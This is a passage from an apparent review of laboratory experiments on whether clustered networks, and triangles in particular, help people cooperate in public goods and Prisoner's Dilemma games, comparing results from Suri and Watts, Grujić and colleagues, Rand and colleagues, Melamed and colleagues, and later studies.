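| The ring with a few links swapped | 0.41 | 2.23 | 4 |
| Random regular graph | 0.09 | 2.01 | 4 |

Contributions declined in much the same way on all five networks. Suri and Watts plot the average contributions as curves but do not list the values. The differences between networks were not statistically significant in any round (smallest p = 0.17). Some curves lie above others, but they did so from the first round, before players had seen anyone else's choice, and little of the difference remains once the curves are shifted to a common starting point.

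The experiment could still have missed a modest effect, because it ran only three to eight games per network and contributions varied a lot between games on the same network. Two of the eight games on the ring had unusually high contributions.

An earlier experiment by Cassar found less cooperation on rings with a few rewired links than on intact rings or random networks. Suri and Watts point out that most of that difference was already present at the start, so the networks probably had little to do with it.

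### Artificial players who give everything or nothing

Many people are conditional cooperators, who contribute more when others do. This is the usual reason for expecting triangles to help people cooperate, since neighbours who are also each other's neighbours can encourage one another. To find out why triangles had not helped, Suri and Watts ran another 30 games in which they had a computer program play four of the 24 positions without telling the other players. The program contributed all 10 points every round in some games and nothing in others. Nearly every human player had exactly one artificial neighbour.

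People gave more when the artificial players gave everything and less when they gave nothing, so they cooperated conditionally. But the effect did not grow with clustering. For each extra point from the generous artificial players, the 20 people together gave an extra 1.04 points on the cliques, 1.38 on the ring of near-cliques and 1.00 on the random regular graph.

Triangles did make players' contributions more alike. Linked players gave more similar amounts than unlinked ones, and the amounts were closer still if the players also shared an artificial neighbour. But Suri and Watts conclude that triangles reinforce generosity and selfishness equally, so the two effects cancel out. In Morita's simulations of the snowdrift game, clustering similarly helped whichever strategy was already in the majority.

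The last 20 network games tested whether generosity spreads from person to person. The program again played four full contributors, now placed in two adjacent pairs, which left some people two steps away from them. If generosity spread, those people should have given more than people in the same positions in the games without artificial players, but they gave slightly less.

People next to two full contributors gave more than people next to none, but less than people next to only one. Suri and Watts suggest that too much generosity tempts people to free-ride. This counts against any account in which groups of investors grow by winning over their neighbors, as in the 1999 model.

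Clustering might still help cooperation survive a sudden shock. Spencer (2018), in *Clustered Networks Protect Cooperation Against Catastrophic Collapse*, simulated conditional cooperators and found that clustered networks could withstand larger shocks of defection. The experiment did not test this, because its artificial defectors were present from the first round.

### Why the result does not refute the evolutionary hypothesis

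In the 1999 model, players copy the neighbour with the highest payoff over thousands of rounds. Suri and Watts' players had ten rounds and saw only what their neighbours gave, not what they earned. In most of the networks they could not have worked out which neighbour earned most, because a neighbour's earnings depended partly on players who were not their own neighbours. They reacted to contributions, which is a different process from the one in the 1999 model.

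The payoffs were also unsuitable for detecting an effect of triangles. Contributions in this game reach only direct neighbours, not players two steps away, so the weak-selection threshold under death-birth updating doesn't depend on C. The threshold is r = 3 on a large network where everyone has five neighbours, and higher with only 24 players. Since r was 2.4, the theory predicts that contributions will fall with or without triangles.

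So the experiment provides little evidence about evolution by imitation, but it is evidence against the simpler idea that people in real groups give more if their neighbours know each other.

### Do people copy their most successful neighbour?

Grujić, Fosco and colleagues (2010), in *Social Experiments in the Mesoscale*, tested imitation under more favourable conditions. They placed 169 students on a 13 by 13 lattice with opposite edges joined, so that everyone had eight neighbours, and had them play a Prisoner's Dilemma modelled on Nowak and May's simulations. Two cooperators earned 7 cents each, a defector earned 10 cents from a cooperator, and all other payoffs were zero. Each player chose one action towards all eight neighbours, then saw what each neighbour had done and earned.

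The temptation to defect was 10/7, or about 1.43, in the units of the earlier simulations. In Segovia-Martin's simulations on the same kind of lattice, imitators kept cooperation at 88 percent when the temptation was 1.45. When Grujić and colleagues simulated imitate-the-best on their own small lattice, cooperation either vanished or took over almost completely.

More than half of the students cooperated at first, but the share fell to about 20 percent within some 25 rounds. The researchers then reshuffled everyone's position after every round, and cooperation stayed at around 20 percent. When they fixed positions again, cooperation started at 32 percent and soon fell to a similar level. The same students played all three parts in this order, so they may have carried their disappointment into the reshuffled part. That could hide some benefit of the lattice early in a game, but not in the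 later rounds, when cooperation was equally low in all three parts.

Over 70 percent of choices matched those of the most successful neighbour, but this is weak evidence of imitation because many matches occur by chance when there are only two actions. Grujić and colleagues found about as many matches after randomly reassigning the players' positions a thousand times while keeping each player's sequence of choices. No student said afterwards that they had copied their most successful neighbour.

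The students' choices depended on their neighbours' choices and on their own previous one. Students who had just cooperated were more likely to cooperate again if more of their neighbours had, and with three or more cooperating neighbours the chance was above half. Those who had just defected rarely cooperated, and were slightly less likely to do so if many neighbours had. Grujić and colleagues call this moody conditional cooperation.

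In the last part, 91 of the 169 students behaved this way, while 69 always or mostly defected and only nine always or mostly cooperated. Those nine had an average of 1.33 neighbours of their own type, compared with the 0.39 expected by chance, but nine people are too few to show much about cooperator clusters.

Under these rules of behaviour, a defector beside a prosperous group of cooperators does not join it, although clusters in the models grow only when defectors do. The review *Networks of reliable reputations and cooperation* (2021) lists low benefit-to-cost ratios and people's habit of matching others regardless of payoffs among the possible reasons why experiments and lattice models disagree.

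### When fixed networks do sustain cooperation

In *Static network structure can stabilize human cooperation* (2014), Rand, Nowak and colleagues tested the second explanation. Their players were arranged in a ring, each linked to the nearest one, two or three people on each side. In each round, a player either did nothing or paid 10 units per neighbour to give every neighbour a fixed benefit. Players saw their neighbours' choices and payoffs. Under the weak-selection rule for two-player games, cooperation should last only if the benefit-to-cost ratio exceeds the number of neighbours.

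In the first experiment, 109 people at Yale played 50 rounds with two neighbours each and a ratio of 6. Cooperation stayed high when positions were fixed and declined when they were reshuffled every round.

The second experiment recruited 1,163 people online for games of 15 rounds. It ran four sessions of each combination of two, four or six neighbours with a ratio of 2, 4 or 6. When the ratio exceeded the number of neighbours, cooperation held steady in the second half of the game, cooperators soon had more cooperating neighbours than defectors did, and defectors no longer earned significantly more. Cooperation kept falling in the other games, including those where the ratio equalled the number of neighbours. Cooperation also declined again when players' positions were reshuffled.

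Most earlier experiments did not meet this condition. The payoffs in Grujić and colleagues' experiment correspond to a ratio of 5.67, and each player had eight neighbours. Rand and colleagues give a ratio of 2.67 for Suri and Watts's experiment, in which each player had five neighbours. Under the rules of that game the ratio is 3.33, because a contributor gives up 0.6 points and its neighbours gain 2 points in total, but both figures are below 5.

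Two earlier experiments met the condition, but cooperation was not stable in either. Rand and colleagues note that one ran each network only once, and that in the other, Kirchkamp and Nagel did not tell players how the payoffs worked.

People could have followed the rule without imitating successful neighbours. If the ratio exceeds the number of neighbours, a single cooperating neighbour covers the whole cost of cooperating. With four neighbours and a ratio of 6, for example, cooperating costs 40 units and one cooperating neighbour brings in 60. People who cooperate as long as they do not lose by it would follow the same rule, as Rand and colleagues acknowledge.

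Simulated players who learn from their own earnings can also reproduce part of the result. In *Reinforcement learning account of network reciprocity* (2017), such players cooperated more on a fixed network than on a reshuffled one when each had two neighbours and the ratio was 6, but not when the ratio was 2.

### An effect of degree or of triangles?

The number of neighbours explains these results without reference to triangles. On a ring with two neighbours per player, C is 0, because a player's two neighbours are not linked to each other. With four neighbours C is 1/2, and with six it is 3/5. Two of the three combinations that met the condition were on the ring with two neighbours, and none were on the ring with six. Wang and Su also interpret the experiment as showing that networks with a smaller average degree have lower thresholds and more cooperation.

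The experiment supports the claim about players, because cooperators did better when they had one another as neighbours and reshuffling removed this advantage. It gives little evidence on whether triangles would help at a given degree, because C and the number of neighbours rose together. An experiment could separate the two by comparing the four-neighbour ring with a random regular graph of the same degree, at a ratio of 6.

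### Experiments that compare clustered and random networks

The best evidence that clustering helps people cooperate comes from a larger study, *Cooperation, clustering, and assortative mixing in dynamic networks* (Melamed et al., 2018). Its 2,675 participants played in clustered or random networks. In some games the links were fixed, and in others people could drop partners and find new ones. Initial clustering predicted cooperation only when the links were fixed.

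According to *Want people to work together?* (Crane, 2018), a player who paid 50 units gave a partner 100, a benefit-to-cost ratio of 2. Under weak-selection theory, a fixed network should not favor cooperation at that ratio among players with two or more partners. If triangles raised cooperation anyway, they did so through a different mechanism, perhaps by protecting conditional cooperators from defectors, as Melamed and colleagues propose. That finding conflicts with Suri and Watts's, although both would be consistent with a modest effect that Suri and Watts's 23 games were too few to detect.

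In nearly every model of these games, players choose one action for all their neighbours. In the same study, people who could choose separately for each partner cooperated as much on fixed networks as on changeable ones. A conditional cooperator who can stop cooperating with one defector without also punishing four cooperators has less reason to defect against everyone.

Triangles could also matter outside the laboratory through gossip, since two people who both know a defector can warn each other. In the model in *Clustering drives cooperation on reputation networks, all else fixed* (2023), clustering raises cooperation in this way when the network's size and degree are held constant. In Melamed and colleagues' experiment, however, information about reputations affected whom people chose as partners but not how much they cooperated.

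Since 2020, several experiments have changed people's links during the game. Shirado and Christakis (2020), in *Network Engineering Using Autonomous Agents Increases Cooperation in Human Groups*, used bots to intervene in people's choice of partners in a public goods game, and cooperation rose from 60.4 to 79.4 percent. In *Scaffolding cooperation in human groups with deep reinforcement learning* (2023), cooperation on fixed networks fell from 69.5 to 42.8 percent over 15 rounds. It fell less when people received random suggestions for changing their links, and less still when the suggestions aimed to bring cooperators together. Both experiments support the idea that cooperators benefit from being linked to each other, but neither isolates the effect of triangles.

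Easley and Guilfoos (2026), in *Cooperation in a Public Goods Game Across Network Structures*, registered an experiment on fixed networks, planned for June and July 2026. They expected groups arranged in a circle to contribute most, followed by those in a cross and then those in a line. None of these shapes contains a triangle, so the experiment varies the number and position of people's links but not clustering.
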